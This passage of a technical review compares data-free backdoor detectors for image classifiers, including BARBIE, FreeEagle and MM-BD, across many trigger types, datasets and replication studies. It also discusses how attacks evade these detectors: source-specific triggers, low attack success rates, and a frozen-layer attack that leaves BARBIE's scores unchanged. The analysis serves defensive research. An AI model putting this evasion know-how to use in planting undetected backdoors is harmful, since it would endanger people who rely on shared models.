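For each indicator, BARBIE records the lowest and highest values among clean networks for the same task, using about 60 networks in the main experiments. One indicator outside its range seems to be enough to raise an alarm, since Zhang and colleagues describe tolerating several as a relaxation of the rule. Because BARBIE checks for values that are too low as well as too high, it can flag a sample-specific trigger as well as a source-agnostic one. But an alarm doesn't identify the target class. It shows only that the network differs from the reference networks, and a clean network trained in an unusual way might differ too.

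Even a clean network trained in the usual way can fall outside a range by chance. If the suspect and 60 reference networks are all clean and come from the same training procedure, the suspect has a 2 in 61 chance, or about 3%, of having the lowest or highest value on a given indicator. A ten-class network has 127 indicators. Many of them rise and fall together, which reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them.

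BARBIE therefore widens the ranges, especially for indicators that vary a lot among clean networks. If s_i is the standard deviation of indicator i and s_min the smallest standard deviation of any indicator, the weight for indicator i is

ω_i = ω_max · (e_i + e₂)/(e_max + e₂), with e_i = ln(s_i/s_min)

where e_max is the largest of the e values and e₂ the second smallest. For example, four indicators with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 get weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times ω_max.

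The published rule divides a positive lower limit by the weight and multiplies a positive upper limit by it. This cannot be exactly what Zhang and colleagues ran, because they set ω_max to 1 or less on all four main datasets, and a weight below 1 narrows the range. With a weight of 0.75, a range from 0.40 to 0.60 would run from 0.53 to 0.45, which is empty. The paper uses different symbols for the weight in the rule and in its definition, so a step may be missing, perhaps adding 1. A weight of 0.25 would then give a factor of 1.25 and widen the same range to 0.32 to 0.75. In their experiments, a larger ω_max lowers both the TPR and the FPR, as widening the range should.

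BARBIE has one more defence against false alarms, for clean networks in which some classes have unusually high or low scores. It averages the difference between the ordinary and isolated representations over all classes, removes the entries below their mean, and multiplies the rest by a factor γ. It then adds the result, δ, to a slightly shortened version of each ordinary representation v:

v′ = (1 − |δ|/|v|)·v + δ

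Because δ is the same for every class, it makes the ordinary representations and their scores more alike. Zhang and colleagues expect the disturbance to affect source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors unusually little, and sample-specific ones unusually strongly. They set γ to 0.1 on GTSRB and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they set it to 0, which switches the step off, because the clean networks had no abnormal scores.

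### What each step contributes

Zhang and colleagues also ran BARBIE with individual steps removed. The table gives the average TPR across their attacks when BARBIE used only ordinary representations, and the FPR with and without widened ranges.

| Dataset and network | TPR, ordinary representations only | FPR, ranges not widened | FPR, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 63.82% | 21.83% | 2.29% |
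| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 41.31% | 19.56% | 3.65% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 92.00% | 16.00% | 3.57% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 98.92% | 22.14% | 0.29% |

Isolated representations are essential on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where raising α from 0 to 0.5 raised the average TPR to 98.81% and 96.78%, respectively. This also limits what we can conclude from the test on real pictures, because that test used CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, and BARBIE missed most of the backdoors there without isolated representations. On ImageNette and GTSRB, ordinary representations were nearly enough.

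Without widening the ranges, BARBIE detected at least 94.92% of the backdoored networks for every attack, but it also flagged about a fifth of the clean ones. Among 990 clean GTSRB networks, that would mean about 220 false alarms, compared with about three for the full method. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of BARBIE's remaining misses on source-specific backdoors to the wider ranges.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the statistics of the whole matrix were enough to detect more than three quarters of the backdoored networks for each attack. On ImageNette, the scores of particular classes provided most of the information, because the scores in a clean ResNet-50 already differ so much between classes that a backdoor hardly changes their overall distribution.

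### Patch results

The main experiments used 200 clean networks per dataset and 200 backdoored networks per attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran FreeEagle. They chose its threshold using some of the backdoored networks, but set BARBIE's ranges using only clean networks. This table gives the TPR on patch triggers.

| Dataset and network | BARBIE, source-agnostic | FreeEagle, source-agnostic | BARBIE, source-specific | FreeEagle, source-specific |
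|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 100% | 90% | 99% | 74% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 100% | 99% | 100% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 90% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 92% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

BARBIE's FPR was between 0.3% and 5.5%, and FreeEagle's between about 3% and 8%. BARBIE's gain over FreeEagle was clearest for source-specific patches, at least 25 percentage points on every dataset. FreeEagle's rates on the four smaller datasets are close to those that Fu and colleagues reported for similar networks, so a badly run baseline probably does not explain the gap. On the two larger datasets, BARBIE detected source-specific patches more often than source-agnostic ones. One would expect the opposite from the strength of the backdoor, and the paper does not explain this result.

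BARBIE did much worse in a later test by Yu and colleagues, who ran its official code on networks with eight patch designs to compare it with their own detector, HTell. Each row below is based on 20 clean networks and either 32 backdoored ones (CIFAR-10) or 40 (GTSRB). The table includes MM-BD, which was not in Zhang's experiments.

| Dataset | Network | BARBIE, TPR | BARBIE, FPR | MM-BD, TPR | MM-BD, FPR |
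|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B3 | 100% | 40% | 88% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 97% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 34% | 80% | 6% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreactResNet-18 | 44% | 60% | 47% | 20% |
| GTSRB | EfficientNet-B3 | 100% | 80% | 43% | 20% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 98% | 80% | 85% | 15% |
| GTSRB | GoogLeNet | 100% | 75% | 18% | 10% |
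| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 98% | 45% | 78% | 5% |
| GTSRB | PreactResNet-18 | 100% | 45% | 95% | 35% |

Two rows use the same dataset and type of network as Zhang's experiments. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 roughly reproduces the original result. GoogLeNet on GTSRB reproduces the TPR of 100%, but the FPR is 75% instead of 0.3%. For GoogLeNet and PreactResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, BARBIE flagged clean networks more often than backdoored ones.

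Across all the triggers in the HTell tests, BARBIE had a true positive rate of 87.85% and a false positive rate of 59.05%. If 10 of 1,000 uploaded models were backdoored, BARBIE would flag about 9 of them and about 585 clean models. The DFBScanner paper by Yu and colleagues gives identical figures for BARBIE, so the two papers provide only one test of it.

Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean networks varied more because they trained each from scratch with a different random seed. The number of reference networks may also matter, since Yu and colleagues averaged fewer than ten clean networks per combination of dataset and architecture, compared with Zhang's 60. With eight reference networks, a clean suspect has a 2 in 9 chance of falling outside an unwidened range on each indicator, compared with 2 in 61 with 60 reference networks.

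*Checkerboard* reports an FPR of 7.3% for the official implementation on 200 clean CIFAR-10 networks, so the code does not always produce such a high FPR. But a platform's clean networks may vary more than those in either study, because they come from many developers who train in different ways.

BARBIE also detected fewer backdoors in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues planted patch backdoors in 48 networks of each of three ResNet sizes, poisoning between 1% and 10% of the training data. BARBIE detected 44 in ResNet-18, 22 in ResNet-34 and 13 in ResNet-50. It also flagged 7 of the 20 clean ResNet-50s (35%), a higher rate than for the backdoored ones (27%). More poisoning did not make the ResNet-50 backdoors easier to detect. BARBIE found 6 at a poisoning rate of 1% and only 2 at 10%. Yu and colleagues used the same number of search steps for all sizes and suggest that larger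 networks need more. That is plausible because the length of the search can affect the score, but they did not test it.

### Running time

Computing the matrix took Zhang and colleagues 0.33 seconds on MNIST, 1.54 on CIFAR-10, 5.60 on ImageNette and 92.65 on GTSRB. GTSRB has about 20 times as many class pairs as CIFAR-10 but took 60 times as long, probably in part because the networks differ.

A full inspection takes much longer. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 91 seconds per network on MNIST, 177 on CIFAR-10 and 3,626, or about an hour, on GTSRB. TinyImageNet took 19,235 seconds, more than five hours. BARBIE took roughly 3 to 14 times as long as FreeEagle in the same tests. The searches for ordinary and isolated representations probably account for most of the time, since the matrix is quick to compute. With the number of search steps held constant, the average time on CIFAR-10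 grew from 67 seconds for ResNet-18 to 149 for ResNet-50. It will rise further if larger networks do need more steps.

### Vision transformers

Zhang and colleagues also tested BARBIE on DeiT, a vision transformer, with patch, blended and filter triggers. On CIFAR-10, ImageNette and GTSRB, it detected every backdoored network, whether the trigger was source-agnostic or source-specific. On MNIST, the TPR ranged from 91.88% to 97.90%. The FPR was at most 2.5% on all four datasets. These rates are as good as those for the other architectures, but they come from a simpler version of the method in which α and γ are both set to 0, so the isolated and ordinary representations minimise the same formula and BARBIE adds no perturbation.

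DeiT is also cut in a different place, so that the classifier part consists only of the head, the last component of the network. In the other networks, Zhang and colleagues put the cut near the middle, for example at the 10th layer of VGG-16 and the 22nd of ResNet-50. Of the three positions they tried in each of these networks, the middle one usually worked best. They suggest that late layers mix the latent representation with information about the label.

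This cut makes BARBIE vulnerable to the frozen-layer attack that Yu's group used against DFBScanner. If an attacker planted a backdoor in a clean transformer without changing its head, BARBIE would compute the same scores for both versions, given the same random starts.

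## Results on blended, filter, natural and composite triggers

FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE were all tested on complex triggers, but the three papers compare different detectors. Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with DF-TND and four methods that need images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with six methods that were given clean images, but not with FreeEagle or BARBIE. Zhang and colleagues compared BARBIE with FreeEagle but not with MM-BD. Yu and colleagues ran all three on the same networks when they tested HTell. In those tests, FreeEagle missed most of the backdoors and BARBIE flagged more than half of the clean networks.

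The figures in the three papers can't be compared directly to rank the detectors, because the test setups differ. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, FreeEagle and BARBIE used VGG-16 networks, while MM-BD used ResNet-18. FreeEagle put source-agnostic triggers on 20% of the training images, while MM-BD poisoned about 1% in its CIFAR-10 patch tests. The two papers also use "blended" for different triggers. FreeEagle mixed a pattern into a large part of the image, and MM-BD mixed in a small noisy patch.

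The results for ABS, a neuron-stimulating detector that all three groups ran as a baseline, give an idea of how much such differences matter. On source-agnostic blended triggers in VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ABS had a TPR of 61% in Fu's tests and 98% in Zhang's. On MNIST, its TPR was 64% in Fu's tests and 24% in Zhang's.

### Blended triggers

The table gives the TPR on blended triggers in Fu's and Zhang's tests. Fu's group used a blend ratio of 0.2. The ImageNet results come from different subsets, with 20 classes in Fu's tests and 10 in Zhang's.

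| Dataset and network | Trigger works on | DF-TND (Fu) | FreeEagle (Fu) | FreeEagle (Zhang) | BARBIE (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | all classes | 8% | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | source class | 17% | 76% | 71% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | all classes | 32% | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | source class | 23% | 73% | 74% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | all classes | 0% | 73% | 74% | 98% |
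| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | source class | 1% | 72% | 71% | 84% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | all classes | 23% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | source class | 9% | 70% | 77% | 96% |

FreeEagle's results in the FreeEagle and BARBIE papers are mostly within about seven points of each other, except for source-agnostic triggers on MNIST. Both groups work at Zhejiang University, but the papers share no authors. This agreement makes it unlikely that BARBIE's lead comes from a badly run FreeEagle baseline.

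That lead is small on GTSRB when the trigger works on all classes, and 24 points on CIFAR-10. BARBIE also raised fewer false alarms. On ImageNette, the ten-class ImageNet subset, it flagged 3.6% of the clean networks in the source-agnostic test, while FreeEagle flagged 11.4%. BARBIE did worst on source-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, where it missed about one backdoor in six.

FreeEagle does much better than DF-TND, but in Fu's tests of source-agnostic blended triggers, on every dataset at least one method with access to clean pictures had a higher TPR than FreeEagle. Neural Cleanse found 100% of the backdoored models on GTSRB and 90% on MNIST without a false alarm, ANP found 96% on ImageNet-R, and STRIP found 92% on CIFAR-10. For source-specific blended triggers, FreeEagle had the highest TPR on all four datasets, although ANP came within two points of it on MNIST.

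Fu and colleagues extend their explanation of the patch results to blended triggers, which are harder for FreeEagle to detect. A blended pattern covers much of the image and affects many more neurons than a patch does, so no single neuron needs a strong connection to the target class, and the bias is less noticeable.

They did not measure the number of neurons or the strength of their connections. The explanation also fits Zhang's results poorly. For source-specific triggers, FreeEagle detected a larger share of blended backdoors than patch backdoors on MNIST (77% against 68%) and CIFAR-10 (71% against 66%). A direct test would be to plant patches of increasing size, keep the attack success rate constant, and check whether FreeEagle's TPR falls.

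### Additive triggers and blended patches

In their main tests, Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried MM-BD on three complex triggers. The faint chessboard and the single brightened pixel are additive, and the noisy patch is blended. The next table shows how often each detector raised an alarm and named the correct target, with each figure based on 30 networks. PT-RED, an earlier detector by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, uses clean pictures to reconstruct a small additive perturbation.

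| Dataset and network | Trigger | Source classes | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | chessboard | one | 87% | 67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | chessboard | all others | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | single pixel | one | 83% | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | single pixel | all others | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | blended patch | one | 87% | 37% | 47% |
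| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | blended patch | all others | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | single pixel | all others | 100% | 40% | 93% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | chessboard | all others | 73% | 90% | 100% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | single pixel | all others | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | blended patch | all others | 100% | 63% | 57% |

PT-RED does well on the additive triggers it was built for but much worse on the blended patch. This supports Wang and Xiang's argument that a reconstruction method depends on guessing how the attacker embeds the trigger. MM-BD's rates vary less across these triggers.

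A defender with clean pictures could also run PT-RED and ABS together and flag a network if either does. Averaged over the six CIFAR-10 rows, this pair found 96% of the backdoors and MM-BD found 91%. But the pair also flagged a third of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 13% for MM-BD.

That 13% is also well above the FPR at which Fu's and Zhang's groups tested their detectors. Wang and Xiang's group tried stricter p-value limits. With a limit of 0.005 instead of 0.05, MM-BD raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10, but its TPR over all five trigger designs, including the two patches, fell from 91.3% to 82.3%.

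MM-BD's lowest detection rate in the table is for the chessboard on GTSRB, where it found 22 of the 30 backdoored networks. The chessboard also fits poorly with the overfitting argument, which predicts abnormally large activations. When Wang and Xiang's group tried to disable the CIFAR-10 backdoors by limiting activations, the chessboard's attack success rate stayed above 99%, while the other triggers fell to about 12% or less. The chessboard's activations were only slightly larger than those of clean pictures.

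MM-BD may still find most chessboard backdoors because its search can make the pattern far brighter than the attacker did, as in the linear classifier. But nobody has checked whether the search produces an image with this brighter pattern.

MM-BD also found fewer backdoors when they had only one source class. Over the three CIFAR-10 triggers in the table, it found 77 of 90 such backdoors, compared with 87 of 90 that used every class except the target as a source. The attackers again added no cover samples, so backdoors trained to work only on the source class should be harder to find. The amount of poisoning matters too. When Yang and colleagues used as little poisoning as the attack allowed, MM-BD found only about half of the blended backdoors with one source class.

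### Filter triggers

Fu's vintage filter replaces the red value r of each pixel with p·√r, where p sets the filter's strength, and leaves green and blue unchanged. If p is 16, a red value of 25 rises to 80, but a value of 225 rises only to 240. On MNIST, Fu's group used the colour negative. Zhang's group used ready-made photo filters such as Nashville and Gotham.

| Dataset and network | Trigger works on | DF-TND (Fu) | FreeEagle (Fu) | FreeEagle (Zhang) | BARBIE (Zhang) |
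|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | all classes | 31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | source class | 28% | 84% | 70% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | all classes | 90% | 99% | 81% | 91% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | source class | 38% | 78% | 74% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | all classes | 0% | 85% | 84% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | source class | 3% | 74% | 74% | 93% |
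| MNIST, CNN-7 | all classes | 0% | 79% | 78% | 98% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | source class | 3% | 72% | 72% | 97% |

FreeEagle compares best with methods that use images when the trigger is a filter. It had the highest TPR of the six detectors in all of Fu's filter tests. On CIFAR-10, for example, the next best detector, ANP, caught 77% of the source-agnostic filter backdoors, while Neural Cleanse, which has no fixed pattern to recover from a filter, missed most of them.

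DF-TND detected 90% of the source-agnostic filter backdoors in ResNet-50, its only high rate on a complex trigger in Fu's tests. It detected at most 31% of these backdoors in the other networks, and its rate on ResNet-50 dropped to 38% when the filter worked on only one source class.

The filter results also raise a problem for Fu's explanation of the blended results. A filter alters nearly the whole picture too, so it should affect many neurons and be about as hard to detect as a blended pattern. But in Fu's tests, FreeEagle found more filter backdoors than blended ones in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and source setting. On CIFAR-10, for instance, its source-agnostic TPR was 85% for the filter and 73% for the blended pattern. The size of the altered area therefore cannot be the only factor. The low blend ratio may also matter because it gives the network a fainter signal, but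 Fu and colleagues did not vary it in these tests.

Wang and Xiang's group tested MM-BD on patches, additive triggers, blended patches, warped, sample-specific and clean-label attacks, and an attack that uses several trigger patterns. Their paper reports no results for filter, natural or composite triggers, so the claim that MM-BD detects backdoors with arbitrary embeddings rests partly on the argument that every trigger must enlarge the target class's margin.

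### Natural and composite triggers

Evidence is most limited for natural triggers. Fu and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-50 networks to label a sheep in a meadow "grey wolf", and the attack succeeded on 91% of the pictures with the trigger. FreeEagle detected 62% of these networks at a false positive rate of 5%. ABS detected 31%, ANP 10%, and DF-TND and Neural Cleanse none.

All 200 networks share one source class, one target class and one trigger, so the 62% may not carry over to other natural triggers. The paper's list of models gives the source as class 13, which is "gown" in its list of classes. "Ram" is class 3, so the 13 is probably a misprint. Zhang's group did not test natural triggers.

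A composite trigger uses no foreign pattern either. Fu's group trained 180 small CNN-7 networks on CIFAR-10 to label a picture that combines two classes as a third class. FreeEagle detected 86% of these backdoors, and DF-TND detected none. ANP, which uses clean labelled pictures, detected 90%. The test used only three of the ten classes, and the attack succeeded 81% of the time, the lowest rate of any attack in Fu's main tests.

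The argument that poisoning leaves a lasting bias also applies to composite triggers. Training on pictures that are half car and half frog, labelled as a third class, raises that class's weights on both car and frog features, which gives FreeEagle two biases to detect.

Zhang and colleagues tested this ordinary composite trigger and a source-agnostic version, in which any two classes in one picture activate the backdoor. BARBIE detected every backdoor of both kinds on all four datasets, while FreeEagle's TPR varied widely.

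| Dataset and network | FreeEagle, any two classes | FreeEagle, one specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99% | 90% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 89% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 68% | 49% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 96% | 13% |

The 49% on CIFAR-10 is far below Fu's 86% on the same dataset. The networks differ, but CNN-7 is not easier to inspect in general, since FreeEagle found only 13% of the specific-pair backdoors in CNN-7 networks trained on MNIST. Fu's choice of three classes may have contributed to the gap. For example, the target's bias would stand out more if those classes resemble few others.

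BARBIE's perfect record deserves some caution, because its alarm shows only that a network differs from the clean reference networks. Composite poisoning adds pictures assembled from two classes, which ordinary training sets do not contain. BARBIE may therefore detect the effect of these unusual pictures as well as the backdoor. Running it on clean networks trained on mixed pictures with correct labels would separate the two explanations.

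### Trigger type against source classes

An attacker can change the form of the trigger or restrict it to a source class. Restricting it to a source class reduces FreeEagle's detection rate more. The table shows the TPR averaged over the four datasets in each paper.

| Detector and test | Trigger works on | Patch | Blended | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle (Fu) | all classes | 98% | 85% | 91% |
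| FreeEagle (Fu) | source class | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| FreeEagle (Zhang) | all classes | 97% | 87% | 86% |
| FreeEagle (Zhang) | source class | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| BARBIE (Zhang) | all classes | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| BARBIE (Zhang) | source class | 97% | 93% | 94% |

Restricting the trigger to a source class lowers FreeEagle's average TPR by 12 to 27 points, while replacing a source-agnostic patch with a blended pattern or filter lowers it by 7 to 14. Among source-specific backdoors, the form of the trigger hardly affects the average. One exception, not visible in the averages, is blended triggers on CIFAR-10. In Fu's tests, FreeEagle's TPR on these was already down to 73% when the trigger worked on all classes, and restricting it to a source class lowered the TPR only to 72%.

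Fu and colleagues attribute the effect to source-specific triggers having to override fewer classes. They take this explanation from Gao and colleagues, who developed STRIP, and do not test it separately. They could test it by raising the number of source classes step by step from one to all.

Such a test would also need to control the amount of poisoning, which differs between Fu's two kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, the source-agnostic attackers put the trigger on about 10,000 relabelled pictures, roughly 1,100 from each class other than the target. The source-specific attackers relabelled 2,500, all from one class, and added cover samples. The source-specific networks were therefore trained on fewer relabelled pictures in total but more from the source class, and either difference could change the bias that FreeEagle measures.

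BARBIE loses only 3 or 4 points when the trigger is source-specific. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these misses to the widened ranges, and their test without widening supports this. The test does not explain why source-specific backdoors produce more borderline networks.

In source-specific tests, Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE beats the best earlier method by an average of 27.72 percentage points, which is its average lead over FreeEagle across four datasets and four triggers. Composite triggers raise this average considerably, mainly because FreeEagle scores only 13% on them on MNIST. For patch, blended and filter triggers alone, the gain is about 22.6 points. With composite triggers included, FreeEagle averages 57% on MNIST, 65% on CIFAR-10, 74% on ImageNette and 76% on GTSRB, while BARBIE averages 97%, 93%, 94% and 100%. FreeEagle's averages for ImageNette and GTSRB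 follow the paper's tables, but are swapped in its text.

FreeEagle's rates also depend on the defender knowing which kind of backdoor to expect, because both groups chose a separate threshold for each attack. Fu's group also applied a single threshold to all of its networks, across every dataset, trigger and source setting. FreeEagle then found 65% of the backdoors at an FPR of 4%, compared with an average of about 83% over the separate settings. ANP found 33% and DF-TND 11%. A platform can't choose a threshold for each trigger, but it usually knows what task a network performs, so it could choose one for each task and might do better than 65%.

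### Tasks with 100 or 200 classes

Fu and colleagues claim that FreeEagle works better on tasks with more classes, and their blended and filter results support this more strongly than their patch results do. For source-agnostic blended triggers, the TPR was 73% and 81% on the two datasets with ten classes, 86% with 20 classes and 99% with 43. The other blended and filter tests show the same order.

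Zhang's group used ResNet-50 for two larger tasks, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The table gives the TPR for complex triggers and includes ABS, which needs clean images. SA stands for source-agnostic and SS for source-specific.

| Dataset | Trigger | FreeEagle, SA | BARBIE, SA | ABS, SA | FreeEagle, SS | BARBIE, SS | ABS, SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | blended | 55.7% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 17.1% | 100% | 0% |
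| CIFAR-100 | filter | 80.3% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | composite | 89.6% | 100% | 100% | 85.6% | 100% | 89.9% |
| TinyImageNet | blended | 0% | 100% | 70.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | filter | 5.7% | 100% | 81.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | composite | 86.0% | 100% | 98.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 1.6% |

FreeEagle found no patch or blended backdoors on TinyImageNet, whether source-agnostic or source-specific. It found 83% of the source-agnostic blended backdoors in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNette, which has ten classes, so the type of network cannot explain the failure on TinyImageNet. The two datasets also contain different pictures, but FreeEagle did worse on the dataset with more classes, which is the opposite of what Fu and colleagues expected. In tests by Yu and colleagues, FreeEagle's TPR was also lowest on TinyImageNet.

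Averaging over many classes can explain some of the failure. In a network with 200 classes, a single raised probability of 0.12 adds only 0.0006 to the target's column average, compared with 0.012 in a network with ten classes. Such a small increase should make source-specific backdoors very hard to detect.

Source-agnostic backdoors raise nearly the whole column, so FreeEagle must miss them for another reason. Clean networks may score higher when they have more classes, because the largest of 200 ordinary averages tends to lie further above the upper quartile than the largest of ten. If so, the preset clean score of 1.0 would be too low, many clean networks would look unusual, and the threshold would have to rise until it exceeded the scores of the backdoored networks. FreeEagle did flag between 1% and 3% of the clean networks in the patch and blended tests on TinyImageNet, but none of the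 backdoored ones.

Neither account fits the composite results, because FreeEagle still found 91.3% of the source-specific composite backdoors on TinyImageNet. Composite poisoning seems to change the classifier part of the model more broadly than a single link between two classes would.

BARBIE did far better on these larger tasks, with an FPR of about 5%. However, ABS did better than BARBIE on source-agnostic triggers on CIFAR-100. It detected 100% of the patch backdoors, compared with BARBIE's 90.32%, and more of the blended and filter backdoors, without flagging any clean networks. The gap on patches may be only a few networks, since 90.32% would fit 28 detections out of 31, but the paper does not give the number of networks for these datasets.

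ABS found none of the source-specific patch, blended or filter backdoors on either dataset, while BARBIE found all of them. A platform with a few clean pictures could therefore use ABS alongside BARBIE, if ABS works as well on the platform's networks as it did on Zhang's. In Fu's tests, ABS found at most 73% of any kind of backdoor.

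## Results on warped, sample-specific and clean-label triggers

Warped and sample-specific triggers change from picture to picture, so they should defeat a detector such as Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a single common pattern. The sample-specific attack in most of these tests is an input-aware backdoor, in which a second network generates a different pattern for each picture. *WaNet* includes a training mode in which the network learns to ignore distorted versions of its warp, so a defender may have to reconstruct the warp almost exactly.

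Clean-label attacks are hard to detect for a different reason. The trigger may be one fixed pattern, but the attacker does not change any labels. Images from other classes therefore do not raise the target class's weights, so the backdoor should leave a weaker trace.

### What different patterns have in common

MM-BD's search only has to find one image with a very large margin for the target class, not a pattern that works on many images. But the argument for expecting such a margin is that the network overfits to a trigger repeated throughout the poisoned data, and a sample-specific trigger never repeats exactly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues reply that these triggers still share semantic features and resemble one another in some latent representation, so the network can overfit to what they have in common.

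They do not measure this resemblance directly, but another of their experiments gives it some support. When they limited neuron activations to disable the backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 12% for input-aware triggers and from 96% to 9% for warps. Both kinds of backdoor therefore seem to depend on unusually large activations, as the overfitting argument predicts, but the experiment does not show that different patterns activate the same neurons.

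While developing HTell, Yu and colleagues found another effect common to networks with eight kinds of backdoor, including input-aware ones. The target class's logit was much higher on random inputs to the head than on clean pictures of other classes, and close to its value on triggered pictures. The head appears to be biased towards the target class across much of the latent space, even when each picture has its own trigger. This supports looking for the backdoor inside the network, as FreeEagle and BARBIE do, more directly than it supports MM-BD's search over images.

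### MM-BD's results on CIFAR-10

The table shows how many backdoored networks MM-BD found in the tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | Networks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 10% | 99% | 8 of 10 |
| Warped (WaNet) | 10% | 96% | 10 of 10 |
| Label-smoothed | 0.16% | 82% | 1 of 1 |
| Label-smoothed | 0.4% | 97% | 1 of 1 |
| Label-smoothed | 1% | 99.9% | 1 of 1 |
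| Clean-label | 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

The results for input-aware and warped triggers are good, but ten networks per attack leave a wide margin of error. Detecting eight of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true detection rate, and detecting all ten gives a lower bound of 69%.

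All 20 of these networks were PreactResNet-18s, the type for which the attacks' inventors published results. In the later HTell tests, MM-BD found fewer than half of the patch backdoors in networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10. Patches should be easier to detect than input-aware triggers, so the differences between the two sets of networks may matter more here than the trigger.

The networks backdoored with warping triggers may also have learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp itself, if the attackers trained them without the mode that teaches a network to ignore distorted warps.

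A label-smoothed attack uses several trigger patterns and relabels each poisoned picture only with some probability. One pattern alone then works only some of the time, which hinders a detector that reconstructs patterns one by one, but all the patterns together activate the backdoor reliably. MM-BD flagged all three networks tested, one at each poisoning rate. This is weak evidence about its detection rate, because a detector that catches half of such backdoors would have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

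### Detection depends on the strength of the attack

MM-BD's detection rate on the clean-label attack rises with the ASR. At an ASR of 11%, it found one network in ten, which is no better than its false alarm rate of 13% on clean CIFAR-10 networks. Missing these networks is not a serious failure, since the trigger hardly works. At an ASR of 65%, MM-BD missed four of the ten networks, which is more serious because a backdoor that succeeds that often could do a great deal of harm.

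Wang, Xiang and colleagues limit their claim in their list of contributions, where they describe the margin as a sign of attacks with a sufficiently high attack success rate (ASR), but in the abstract they claim to detect arbitrary types of backdoor embedding without this condition. They summarise the results as detection of more than eight networks in ten when the ASR exceeds 80%. "At least eight" would be accurate, because MM-BD detected exactly eight of the input-aware networks and eight of the clean-label networks with an ASR of 88%.

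The ASR and the number of poisoned pictures rise together in this test, so MM-BD's results may depend on either. The poisoning rates are probably shares of the target class, because a clean-label attacker alters only pictures in that class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and so cannot poison a quarter of the whole training set. If so, the attackers altered 1,250 pictures at the highest rate and 20 at the lowest. The experiments with Class Subspace Orthogonalization don't settle the question either, because MM-BD alone found far more clean-label backdoors there after the attackers doubled the share of poisoned data. Training networks with the same number of poisoned pictures but different ASRs would show which matters.

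Other detectors share MM-BD's dependence on the attack success rate (ASR). Riaz and Yu (2026) report in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that the signals used by FreeEagle, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors weaken as the ASR falls, until the detectors classify backdoored networks as clean.

### FreeEagle and BARBIE on clean-label attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested FreeEagle and BARBIE on two attacks that they class as clean-label. NARCISSUS adds a pre-optimised trigger to images of the target class. The other attack fine-tunes a trained network on substitute data, so it is quite different from ordinary clean-label poisoning. The table gives the TPR.

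| Dataset and network | FreeEagle, NARCISSUS | BARBIE, NARCISSUS | FreeEagle, fine-tuning | BARBIE, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 56.63% | 100% | 95.30% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94.48% | 96.81% | 97.32% | 100% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 88.22% | 100% | 75.54% | 100% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 98.00% | 100% | 99.48% | 100% |

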